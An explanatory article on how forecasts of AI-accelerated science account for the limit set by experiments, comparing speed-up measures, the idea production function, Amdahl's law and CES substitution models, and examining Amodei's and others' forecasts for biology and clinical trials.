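# How forecasts of AI-accelerated science model the limit set by experiments

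## What a tenfold or hundredfold speed-up of science means

Forecasts of AI-accelerated science predict how much faster research would progress if AI systems did most of the thinking. They come from economists, AI forecasters and the heads of AI companies, and their figures differ by a factor of ten or more. AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that develop them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by academics and staff of AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. But research also needs experiments, which take machines, materials and time. Much of the disagreement between forecasts comes from how they account for experiments.

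The speed-up is how many times faster research progresses than it did before AI did most of the thinking. At a tenfold speed-up, a century of progress takes a decade, and a year of progress takes about five weeks. At a hundredfold speed-up, a century of progress takes a year, and a year of progress takes less than four days. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) replay history from 1925 at ten times its actual speed in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on the social consequences of very fast technological change. Astronauts then reach the Moon in mid-1929, and around 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. At a hundred times the actual speed, that gap would be about three weeks.

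### Three quantities with one name

Forecasters use "speed-up" to mean the rate of progress at one moment, the average rate over a period, or several years of progress made in fewer years. These three measures can differ widely for the same forecast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, measure speed-up as the rate of progress at one moment. Their "AI R&D progress multiplier" is 5 when one week of work on AI software with AI help achieves as much as five weeks without it. They guess a multiplier of 5 for the first AI that codes better than a company's best engineer, and 2,000 for an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

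While the pace of progress is rising, the average speed-up over a period is lower than the speed-up at its end. The efficiency of AI software now doubles about every 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI does all the research on that software, each doubling might take 76 per cent as long as the one before. Nine doublings would then take roughly 17 months, and by the end progress would be more than ten times faster than today. At today's pace, nine doublings would take about 40 months, so the average speed-up over the 17 months would be only about 2.4 times.

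A claim about compressed years depends on what the forecaster assumes would happen without AI. For MacAskill and Moorhouse, a century of progress is a hundred years in which the number of researchers keeps growing by 4 per cent a year and technology by 1.25 per cent. Kokotajlo and Lifland count "human-only" years, in which the number of researchers and the stock of computer chips both stay fixed. They estimate that people would need 19 such years to get from an AI that matches the best human AI researchers to one that far exceeds them, and that AI would do it in about 0.3 years, a ratio of about 60. The ratio would be smaller if measured against recent history, when the numbers of researchers and chips both grew.

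The meaning of a speed-up also depends on what speeds up. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that about half of current AI progress comes from greater computing power, so they count a large speed-up of software as roughly half as large for AI progress overall. METR (2025), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked forecasters about a threefold acceleration of AI progress before 2029. It defined progress as growth in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, but the forecasters' written reasons suggested that some had understood the question differently.

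### Thinking and experiments

Research has two inputs in these forecasts, cognitive labour and experiments. Cognitive labour is the thinking done by people or AI systems, which includes reading, forming hypotheses, designing tests, writing code and interpreting results. Experiments are the tests that must be run, on a computer or in the world, to find the answer. An experimental bottleneck is the limit on progress that remains when cognitive labour is plentiful but experiments are not.

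In AI research, the experiments are computational. Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch a typical month at an AI company in which most of the chips work on one very large training run. Teams divide up the rest, and each does about one small training run a week, with still smaller runs in between to find bugs. They guess that if AI made the coding a hundred times faster, research as a whole would go only five times faster, because the teams would still have to wait for runs to finish and work out what the results mean.

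*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes two ways computational experiments could limit progress. A fixed stock of chips limits throughput, because only so many experiments can run side by side. Training each new generation of AI could also take months, which is a problem of latency, the time from the start of an experiment to its result. Eth and Davidson expect both limits to slow progress but think workarounds are plausible, since better algorithms have in the past reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs.

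More efficient algorithms do not remove the limit set by physical experiments in fields such as biology, medicine and materials science. They do not make cells divide faster or shorten the years over which a drug trial must follow its patients. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that physical labour, laboratory equipment and pilot plants also stay scarce when thinking becomes abundant. They expect progress to speed up most in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and less in drug development or high-energy particle physics.

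Most formal models concern computational experiments, while most public promises concern physical ones. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, for example, has predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. A figure from a model of AI software is therefore weak evidence about medicine without a further argument connecting the two. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even AI that surpasses people in general may not speed up technology much, because experiments, new supply chains and regulation take time. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones goes beyond computational experiments and applies one framework to fields from cancer therapeutics to software design. He finds that the gain in each field depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of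 the bottlenecks.

### The idea production function

Many of the models share an equation from the economics of growth, the idea production function:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. For a whole economy, economists usually measure it as total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and capital produces. For AI software, it can be measured as the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given performance. S is research effort, counted in researchers or their equivalent in AI systems, and α is a constant that sets the scale.

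The exponent λ (lambda) is the parallelisation penalty. It accounts for researchers duplicating one another's results when they work at the same time, and for problems that can't be divided into pieces. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, which they take from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, a hundredfold increase in effort multiplies the pace by 100^0.75, or about 32.

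The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the effective number of researchers grew roughly twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. With β at 2.4, each doubling of the technology level cuts the growth that a given research effort produces to about a fifth. Past data constrain the ratio of λ to β much more tightly than either alone, because on a steady path technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. Bloom and colleagues therefore put β at 3.1 if λ is 1 and at 2.4 if λ is 0.75, which leaves the ratio almost unchanged.

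The two exponents imply that a brief tenfold speed-up takes much less research effort than a lasting one. With λ at 0.75, reaching ten times the old pace initially takes about 21.5 times the effort. To hold that pace for a decade, effort must keep growing by some 40 per cent a year because ideas get harder to find, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put the total increase at 600 times or more. A hundredfold pace initially takes about 464 times the effort. The extra effort needed for harder ideas depends on how much progress has accumulated, so a century's worth of progress multiplies the effort by the same factor whether it takes ten years or one.

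The exponents for AI software are very different. Chan and colleagues average estimates for three subfields and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. A λ above 1 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, but there are reasons to distrust this estimate. The underlying study counts researchers by the number of people who published papers. It also covers years in which computing power grew quickly, which may account for some of the progress attributed to researchers. The ranges of uncertainty are wide. Chan and colleagues mainly conclude that λ is larger than β. If so, once AI does the research, each improvement adds enough research effort to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and progress accelerates. For the economy as a whole, λ is less than a third of β.

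The equation has no term for experiments, but the data behind its exponents reflect them. Chan and colleagues note that Bloom and colleagues measured research input as money spent, which pays for equipment as well as people. When laboratories hired more scientists, they also bought more instruments. A forecaster who raises S but leaves the instruments unchanged is using the exponents outside the conditions in which they were estimated, so the forecast will probably be too high.

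Forecasters model the limit set by experiments in three ways. Some treat experiments as fixed waiting time. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering under which the part of a job that cannot be accelerated limits the gain on the whole. If AI does 40 per cent of the work 90 times faster, the whole job goes only about 65 per cent faster. Duraisamy calls this analysis simplistic because it assumes that the bottlenecks do not change. Others treat experiments as an input that thinking can partly replace. Researchers with abundant cognitive labour can choose more informative experiments, run smaller ones and catch faulty designs before running them. How far this substitution goes determines whether the speed-up has a ceiling. A third approach assumes that automation loosens the limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people, perhaps directed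 by AI scientists, to run many more experiments at first, and robots to take over later.

### The standard test

These approaches can be compared by calculating what each predicts if cognitive labour rises a thousandfold while experiments stay unchanged. A thousandfold rise is a moderate assumption for AI research. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could already run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if AI systems of expert ability cost no more to run than today's. Such companies employ thousands of people. For science as a whole, MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario has research effort growing fivefold a year after AI matches human researchers, so it would rise a thousandfold in a little over four years.

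With no experimental limit, the idea production function gives 1,000 times the old pace if λ is 1, and about 178 times if λ is 0.75. Both figures are for the first day. If cognitive labour then stays at its new level, the pace falls as technology advances, because ideas get harder to find. The table follows the equation until technology has advanced as much as it would in a century without AI, at 1.25 per cent a year.

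| λ | β | Speed-up on the first day | Time to complete a century of progress | Speed-up at the end of that century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 1,000 | about 14 months | about 21 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 178 | about 3.5 years | about 9 |

At λ = 0.75, the same thousandfold rise in thinking is therefore a 178-fold speed-up if the forecaster quotes the first day, 28-fold if they quote the average and ninefold if they quote the last day. Experiments reduce these figures further.

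The test also applies the equation far outside the range of its data. Economists have checked such models against growth of a few per cent a year, but with the λ of 1.40 for AI software, the equation would give an initial speed-up of almost 16,000. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that no constant λ can hold over such a range. He imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it, and probably repeat this several times. In his model, the pace depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the tools for dividing work among many researchers and combining their results.

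MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a version of this objection in a footnote, crediting it to Trammell. They suppose that a growing AI workforce does the easily divided tasks first and afterwards mostly waits for experiments that must be done in sequence. The pace of research then rises with the logarithm of effort. If a small increase in effort has the same effect as before, when the exponent was 0.75, a thousandfold rise in effort gives about six times the old pace instead of 178. Their ten-million-fold rise gives about thirteen times the old pace, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

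Trammell considers the size of the effect an open empirical question that researchers have barely studied. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat one another's work.

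## Experiments as waiting time that cannot be shortened

The simplest way to include experiments in the standard test is to treat them as waiting time. Suppose a research project takes ten years, and for one of those years the researchers can only wait while cells grow or animals age. AI might compress the other nine years to almost nothing, but the project would still take at least a year.

Let s be the share of a project's time that nobody can shorten, and k the speed-up of everything else. If the project used to take one unit of time, the waiting still takes s and the rest now takes (1 − s)/k. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speed-up:

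speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

This is Amdahl's law, which Duraisamy writes in terms of 1 − s, the share that AI can accelerate. As k, the factor by which AI accelerates that share, grows, (1 − s)/k shrinks towards zero and the overall speed-up approaches 1/s. The limit is therefore tenfold if s is 10 per cent and a hundredfold if s is 1 per cent.

| Fixed share s | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | Ceiling |
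|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

The column for k = 1,000 gives the result of the standard test if a thousandfold rise in cognitive labour makes thinking a thousand times faster. The overall speedup is then about 9.9 when the fixed share, s, is 10 per cent and 91 when it is 1 per cent. With the parallelisation penalty at 0.75, thinking goes only 178 times faster, and the overall speedups are 9.5 and 64. If the gain from extra researchers is logarithmic, thinking goes about six times faster, and they fall to 4.0 and 5.7. When s is 10 per cent, the overall speedup is nearly the same for any k above a hundred, but a forecaster who puts s at 1 per cent also has to know how well thinking divides among many researchers.

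A fixed share of 1 per cent is a strong claim, because it implies that all the unavoidable waiting in a ten-year drug project, from the first cell culture to the last patient's final check-up, adds up to about five weeks.

The forecaster also has to measure s along the steps that determine when the project ends. Scientists plan, write and analyse data while their experiments run, so AI that did this work instantly would not make the project end sooner. If scientists reported that experiments took up a tenth of their working hours, s could still be far above 10 per cent.

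The formula keeps the length of each experiment fixed but lets the number run each year grow. A field that progresses ten times faster and needs as many experiments per result as before has to run ten times as many experiments a year. If its laboratories are already at capacity, it needs more of them. The formula therefore overestimates the possible speedup under a strict version of the standard test, in which laboratories cannot run more experiments a year than before.

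### Duraisamy's estimates for particular fields

Duraisamy sorts the obstacles to research into five kinds: insight and theory, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification and regulation. He expects AI to speed up insight and routine labour, along with parts of experimentation and verification.

He guesses that thinking and routine work make up about 90 per cent of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, where experiments are cheap and a computer can check some proofs in milliseconds. That would limit the speed-up to tenfold. He puts the share that AI can address in commercial aviation at about 30 per cent, which would limit the speed-up to about 1.4 times, and he rules out a tenfold speed-up under any circumstances. Manufacturers must still build prototypes, run thousands of hours of physical tests, convince regulators and set up production lines, and airlines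 must then replace fleets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. He gives no figure for drugs and materials, but writes that AI might design promising drug candidates in hours, while synthesising them and testing them in mice and then in people would take years.

These shares are rough guesses, and the same error matters far more in some fields than in others. If the fixed share in aviation is 60 per cent instead of 70, the ceiling rises from 1.4 to 1.7. If the fixed share in mathematics is zero instead of 10 per cent, there is no ceiling. The formula is therefore fairly informative about fields where physical work takes most of the time, but much less informative about fields close to pure thought.

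### Amodei's case for a tenfold speed-up in biology

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is the fullest account of these limits by the head of an AI laboratory. It describes what AI could do for health, prosperity and government if all goes well. Amodei worked in biology and neuroscience before he moved to AI, and his argument is most detailed on biology. His forecast starts from the arrival of "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. This AI can work alone for days or weeks and direct laboratory equipment or people through a computer. Its developer can run millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

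Faster thinking shortens a single chain of reasoning, so k for one project would be between 10 and 100. Millions of copies allow many projects to run at once.

Amodei asks what he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, and how soon. He compares it to an air force that has run out of planes and gains little from hiring more pilots. In his account, five things play the part of the planes:

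- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals, machines and people take time to respond, and scientists often have to run experiments in sequence.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for even very powerful AI to predict much further ahead than people can.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei includes the legal requirements on clinical trials here.
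- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Only the speed of the outside world is waiting time in the formula's sense, though missing data and complexity add to the wait because scientists must run more experiments. Amodei expects most of these limits to weaken. For instance, AI might develop ways to learn from cell cultures what scientists now learn from live animals. The share s would then fall over the years, whereas a strict use of Amdahl's law keeps it fixed.

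His figure for biology is based on his view that a small number of discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most are tools for measuring living systems or changing them precisely, such as CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He argues that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10.

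He supports this with three observations. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than long searches. Many discoveries also come years later than they could have. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Finally, successful projects are often small and start as afterthoughts, so ingenuity seems to matter more than large resources.

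The evidence from repeat discoverers is ambiguous, because a scientist with one famous discovery also attracts better staff, more money and earlier access to new instruments. The history of CRISPR supports Amodei better, but only partly. Biologists took about 20 years to show that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses, and another five years of experiments, several of which built on earlier ones, to turn it into an editing tool. If AI had eliminated the first 20 years but not shortened the last five, the editing tool would have arrived in a fifth of the time.

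Discoveries made long after they become possible also form a backlog, but a limited one. If one major discovery becomes possible each year and is made 25 years later, the backlog is about 25 at any time. AI making ten a year would use it up in two and a half years. Further discoveries would then have to be ones that people would have made much later or never, or new ones that depend on the first batch. Amodei believes the backlog is in the hundreds, based partly on his own experience as a biologist.

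The rest of biology must also speed up. If major discoveries drive half of all progress and come ten times faster, while the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress is 5.5 times faster. Amodei avoids this lower figure by claiming that nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from the major discoveries.

Amodei offers AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as proof that AI can outdo decades of human modelling. Duraisamy instead emphasizes the data AlphaFold learned from, which he roughly estimates took scientists 100,000 PhD-years to produce. Thinking can advance very fast where experimenters have already collected such data, but elsewhere someone has to do the experiments first. Amodei himself says that biology lacks clean data of this kind.

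### Why a hundred years in one year is harder than a thousand in ten

Amodei argues that fitting a century of progress into one year would require too many things to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of microscopes and expensive laboratories. Experiments and hardware take a certain amount of time, and scientists have to repeat them a certain number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. He is nevertheless open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

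Compressing a thousand years of progress into ten is a hundredfold speed-up, and so is compressing a hundred years into one. A forecaster using the fixed-share formula would have to accept both or reject both. Amodei can accept one and doubt the other because he assumes a delay that stays the same no matter how much research is done. More laboratories and AI researchers let scientists complete more experiments a year, but each experiment takes as long as before.

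A programme might have five rounds of research, each of which depends on the result of the one before. If each round takes four years of thought and preparation and one year of experiment, the programme takes 25 years and s is 20 per cent. If AI removes the time for thought and preparation, five years of experiments remain and the programme finishes five times sooner. Thinking a thousand times faster has nearly the same effect, because it shortens the 20 years of thought to about a week.

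Now suppose that AI runs twenty such programmes at once, on twenty separate questions, and all of them finish at the end of year 5. A single team working at the old pace would have needed 500 years to complete them one after another, so output over the five years is a hundred times higher. However, no programme finishes before the end of year 5.

| Years since the start | Finished at the old pace | Finished by one programme at a time, without thinking time | Finished by twenty programmes at a time, without thinking time |
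|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 40 |
| 25 | 1 | 5 | 100 |

In this example, 500 years of progress fit into five years, but not even 25 years of progress fit into one.

The hundredfold output also needs a hundred times as many experiments. The old team ran one every five years, and the twenty programmes together run twenty a year. This violates the standard test's condition that experiments stay unchanged. With a single laboratory that can hold one experiment at a time, the gain stops at fivefold, which comes entirely from using the laboratory during the four years in five when it used to stand empty. Few real laboratories stand empty that long, because other teams use them. So Amodei's hundredfold possibility depends on growth in laboratory capacity as well as on intelligence.

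Rounds of experiments that depend on earlier results also limit what "a thousand years of progress" can mean. If human researchers take five years per round, one line of research goes through 200 rounds in a thousand years. If each experiment takes AI a year, it can complete only ten successive rounds in a decade, however many lines of research it pursues in parallel. It could make as many discoveries as a thousand years of human research, but none that required more than ten successive rounds. Even a century of human research contains 20 rounds in this example. To fit them into a decade, AI would have to halve the length of each experiment or make half of the rounds unnecessary.

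Amodei's tenfold figure therefore depends on how long the chains in biology are. He thinks many major discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, but some of his own examples do. Scientists use genome sequences to choose where CRISPR should cut, and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells, relies on earlier methods for putting genes into cells. He adds in a footnote that AI could shorten the chains by learning more from a first round of experiments and using the results to narrow down the second.

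Amodei also expects powerful AI to help build even more powerful AI, but thinks this will matter less for science than one might expect, because other factors will limit progress. The fixed-share formula gives the same result. At s = 10 per cent, raising k from 100 to 1,000 lifts the speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9. However, much stronger AI might also lower s, by avoiding experiments in ways that human scientists would miss. Amodei's view that limits weaken over time allows for this, but he does not estimate how quickly it would happen.

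### How long laboratory experiments take

Niko McCarty, a founding editor of the magazine Asimov Press, replied in November 2024 with *Levers for Biological Progress*. He agreed that a century of rapid progress was possible, but described many of the present bottlenecks as biophysical. He thinks the greatest is probably the speed of experiments, because it limits how many ideas biologists can test.

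Cloning, which means copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into living cells, is a step in most molecular biology experiments and takes up to a week. Much of the wait is for cells to multiply. The bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in good conditions, and human cells divide about once a day. Growing a single cell into 33 million takes 25 doublings, which is a little over eight hours for *E. coli* and three and a half weeks for human cells.

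McCarty points out that biologists can choose or engineer cells that divide faster. The bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* doubles every 9.4 minutes and would complete the 25 doublings in less than four hours. He estimates that faster-growing *E. coli*, or cloning methods without living organisms, could take a day or two off an experiment. That would speed up a week of cloning by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4, far less than tenfold. Even smaller gains would save millions of hours a year across the more than 500,000 life scientists in the United States.

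Other improvements McCarty wants would raise throughput. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to about $0.10, but has not fallen since 2020. Cheaper DNA would let biologists test more designs at once, but each test would take as long as before.

Biologists also need many rounds of experiments because they can predict so little. McCarty notes that when a gene is moved from a plant into *E. coli*, nobody knows whether the bacterium will make a working protein until someone tries it. Experiments also fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. He quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months on a failing project before finding that a chemical from a rubber gasket was disrupting a reaction. Part of those six months belongs in s, because finding such a fault requires someone to notice an oily film in a dish or run further tests. A forecaster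 might mistakenly count all six months as thinking time, which AI could compress.

### Clinical trials

Trials in people are the longest unavoidable wait in medicine, and Amodei argues that they are long largely because most drugs work poorly. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need very large studies to show that it does more good than harm. Drugs that work much better would go through trials faster, and he considers about a year from start to finish realistic. He also assumes that developers will need only "a few tries". Many drugs could go through trials at the same time, so he considers these delays compatible with his forecast of 5 to 10 years.

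The statistics partly support him, because the number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect. A trial with the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect needs about 390 patients in each group if the drug shifts the outcome by a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much patients differ, but only about 25 if the shift is four times as large. A smaller trial recruits faster and costs less, but the researchers still have to wait until the drug has had time to work.

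Amodei's main example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which won approval in nine months; he thinks two months would have been possible. In the United States this was an emergency authorisation, and full approval of the first vaccine followed in August 2021. The virus was also spreading so quickly that enough unvaccinated participants fell ill within months to show that the vaccines worked. Trials for most diseases take longer to produce a result. McCarty, who does not discuss trials as a bottleneck, mentions the drug lenacapavir, which gave complete protection against HIV in a trial of 5,300 women. Even with an effect that large, the trial needed thousands of participants, because only a small fraction of them would have caught HIV in any one year without the drug.

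The one-year figure looks optimistic beside Amodei's own later estimate. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* put the typical time for a drug candidate to pass through the American or European regulatory process at seven to eight years. If each try takes a year, three tries in sequence take three years, which leaves time in a decade for the laboratory work that comes first. At seven to eight years each, three tries take 21 to 24 years, and only one fits in a decade. His forecast for medicine thus requires trials to become seven or eight times faster, on top of everything AI does in the laboratory.

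Trials run in parallel can replace trials run in sequence if the candidates are independent. Suppose each drug has a one-in-ten chance of working, and the drugs fail for unrelated reasons. If a company tests 30 at once, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one works, and the company finds out in the time one trial takes. Testing in parallel does not help if all 30 drugs rest on the same mistake. Amodei writes that researchers have struggled to find the cause of Alzheimer's disease. If all 30 drugs target the wrong cause, they will all fail, and the developers will have to begin another round of trials.

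Ageing is the clearest case of a wait that parallel work cannot shorten. Amodei includes a doubling of the human lifespan among the possible achievements of the 5 to 10 years, but concedes in a footnote that it may be impossible to tell within that time whether it has happened. He hopes for reliable biomarkers of ageing, measurements that show early whether a treatment is working. In the June 2026 essay, he recommends that regulators prepare to accept such substitutes for long-term outcomes, particularly for ageing and degenerative brain diseases. But researchers need evidence that a biomarker predicts the outcome itself before they can trust it. They can look for that evidence in the records of past patients, but such records may not exist for a new kind of treatment.

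### Amodei's figures in 2026

Amodei's later essays keep the tenfold figure. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he again expected a century of scientific and economic progress in a decade, wrote that a century of medical progress was possible "in a few years", and repeated his earlier suggestion that the economy might grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year.

Amodei's account of the obstacles has shifted towards regulation. In 2024 he expected better drugs to speed up their own approval to a large extent. By June 2026 he still expected this, but warned that without reform AI would "jam or overload" the regulatory system by sending it many more candidates. Agencies can review only so many drugs at a time, and this limit on throughput adds to the latency of the trials themselves.

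Amodei has also moved the starting point of his forecast. In 2024 he counted the 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI, which he thought could come as early as 2026. In September 2026 he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", which starts the count immediately. In the same essay he called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models, and thought that even an extra year or two before the most dangerous capabilities arrive would be valuable. If drug candidates continue to take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, a drug approved in 2036 must enter it by 2028 or 2029, and one approved in 2031 must already be in it.

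## Experiments as an input that thinking can partly replace

The fixed-share formula gives researchers no way to save an experiment by thinking harder, although they do this all the time. A chemist may spend a week on theory and strike half the candidate compounds off the list before making any of them. An AI researcher who studies the early results of a training run may stop it on the second day instead of the tenth. To allow for such savings, economists use a production function, a formula that turns quantities of two inputs into a quantity of output. The dispute over whether AI research will run short of computing power has mostly used the CES function:

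Y = [a K^ρ + (1 − a) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of research, K is the number of experiments that researchers can run in a given time, and L is cognitive labour. In AI research, K usually stands for computing power. If K and L both start at 1, Y starts at 1 too, and its later value is the speed-up. The weight a lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much experiments matter at the start. When a is 0.5, one per cent more experiments raises the pace by half a per cent, and so does one per cent more cognitive labour.

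The parameter ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 the formula becomes Y = aK + (1 − a)L, and research could continue without any experiments. At very negative values Y is close to the smaller of K and L, so extra thinking achieves almost nothing. At ρ = −1, with K held at 1, the formula is Amdahl's law, with a in place of the fixed share s and L in place of k. The waiting-time calculations are one case of the CES function, and values of ρ between −1 and 0 describe research in which thinking replaces experiments more easily than in those calculations.

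At ρ = 0 the exponent 1/ρ is undefined, but when ρ is very small, K^ρ is close to 1 + ρ ln K (ln is the natural logarithm), and as ρ approaches 0 the formula approaches K^a × L^(1 − a), the Cobb-Douglas function. In this case, each extra unit of thinking adds less than the one before, but the pace can rise without limit.

Economists usually measure substitution by the elasticity σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by one per cent. If σ is 0.7 and wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 7 per cent more machines per worker. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the inputs are complements.

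### The ceiling

Suppose experiments stay at K = 1 while cognitive labour grows. If ρ is negative, L^ρ is 1 divided by a positive power of L, so it shrinks towards zero. Only a remains inside the brackets, and the speed-up approaches

ceiling = a^(1/ρ)

With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.3, the ceiling is 0.5 to the power −3.33, or about 10.

A laboratory that tries to keep its old pace with fewer experiments meets the same limit. At these values, it would have to think 2.4 times as much to make up for losing half its experiments, and 11 times as much to make up for losing three-quarters. Losing nine-tenths would take about 56 million times as much thinking, and no amount would make up for losing slightly more than that. Under the Cobb-Douglas function, the laboratory would have to think only 2, 4 and 10 times as much to make up for the same three losses.

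The table gives the ceiling for various values of ρ, and the speed-up when thinking has grown by a given factor. The standard test is growth by a factor of 1,000.

| ρ | σ | Ceiling (a = 0.5) | Thinking × 10 | Thinking × 1,000 | Thinking × 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| −0.3 | 0.77 | 10 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 9.6 |
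| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 24 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 | 2.9 | 13.4 | 46 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 109 |
| 0 | 1 | none | 3.2 | 31.6 | 1,000 |

A ceiling of ten and a ceiling of a hundred correspond to σ of about 0.77 and 0.87. Few measurements in economics are precise enough to tell these values apart, and small changes in the inputs have almost the same effect under either one. For example, if a laboratory doubles its thinking and keeps its experiments fixed, its pace rises by a factor of 1.39 at ρ = −0.3 (σ ≈ 0.77), 1.40 at ρ = −0.15 (σ ≈ 0.87) and 1.41 at ρ = 0 (σ = 1).

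The difference is also modest in the standard test. A thousandfold rise in thinking gives a speed-up of 6.8 with the ceiling of ten and 13.4 with the ceiling of a hundred, so a tenfold higher ceiling only about doubles the speed-up. This is because a higher ceiling takes far more thinking to approach. Thinking must grow about 130-fold to reach half of the ceiling of ten, and about 2.5-million-fold to reach half of the ceiling of a hundred. If the parallelisation penalty also applies, with λ at 0.75, the thousandfold rise counts as only 178-fold, and the speed-ups are 5.3 at ρ = −0.3, 8.2 at −0.15 and 13.3 at 0.

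The weight a matters as much as ρ. At ρ = −0.3, lowering a from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the ceiling from 10 to about 100, while raising it to 0.75 cuts the ceiling to 2.6. Two forecasters who agree on the ceiling can still disagree almost threefold about the speed-up below it. In the standard test of a thousandfold rise in thinking, two combinations with a ceiling of about 100 give a speed-up of about 35 (a = 0.25 and ρ = −0.3) and 13.4 (a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.15).

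The ceiling also depends on the starting date. As thinking outgrows experiments, experiments become the scarcer input and their weight, a, rises. Suppose a was 0.5 at the start, ρ is −0.3 and thinking has since grown tenfold. Research is then already 2.6 times faster, and a is now about 0.67. The remaining speed-up is at most 3.9 times, and multiplying this by 2.6 gives the original ceiling of ten. A forecaster who measures a today and applies the resulting ceiling to the pace before AI therefore leaves out the speed-up that has already happened.

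### An elasticity borrowed from factories

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, applied this reasoning to AI research in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. It had earlier estimated that a "software-only singularity", in which AI research keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, was about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. It now considered such a singularity unlikely because research also needs data from experiments.

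Among the kinds of software Epoch AI had studied, AI had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest improvement in efficiency, both around three to four times a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but Epoch AI acknowledged that it does not show how well thinking could replace them, and that it knew of no good estimate of this for AI research. It therefore borrowed a figure from manufacturing, where σ between machines and workers was 0.7. In its view, this was low enough to make such a singularity "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency".

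The figure comes from *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014), a study of American factories. Oberfield and Raval compared plants in areas with different wages to see how much more machinery plants use where labour is expensive. They then accounted for customers switching between plants. When wages rise, plants that rely on machines gain a cost advantage and take business from the others, so the sector as a whole shifts towards machines more than the average plant does. In the final manuscript, they estimated σ at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for individual plants and 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole.

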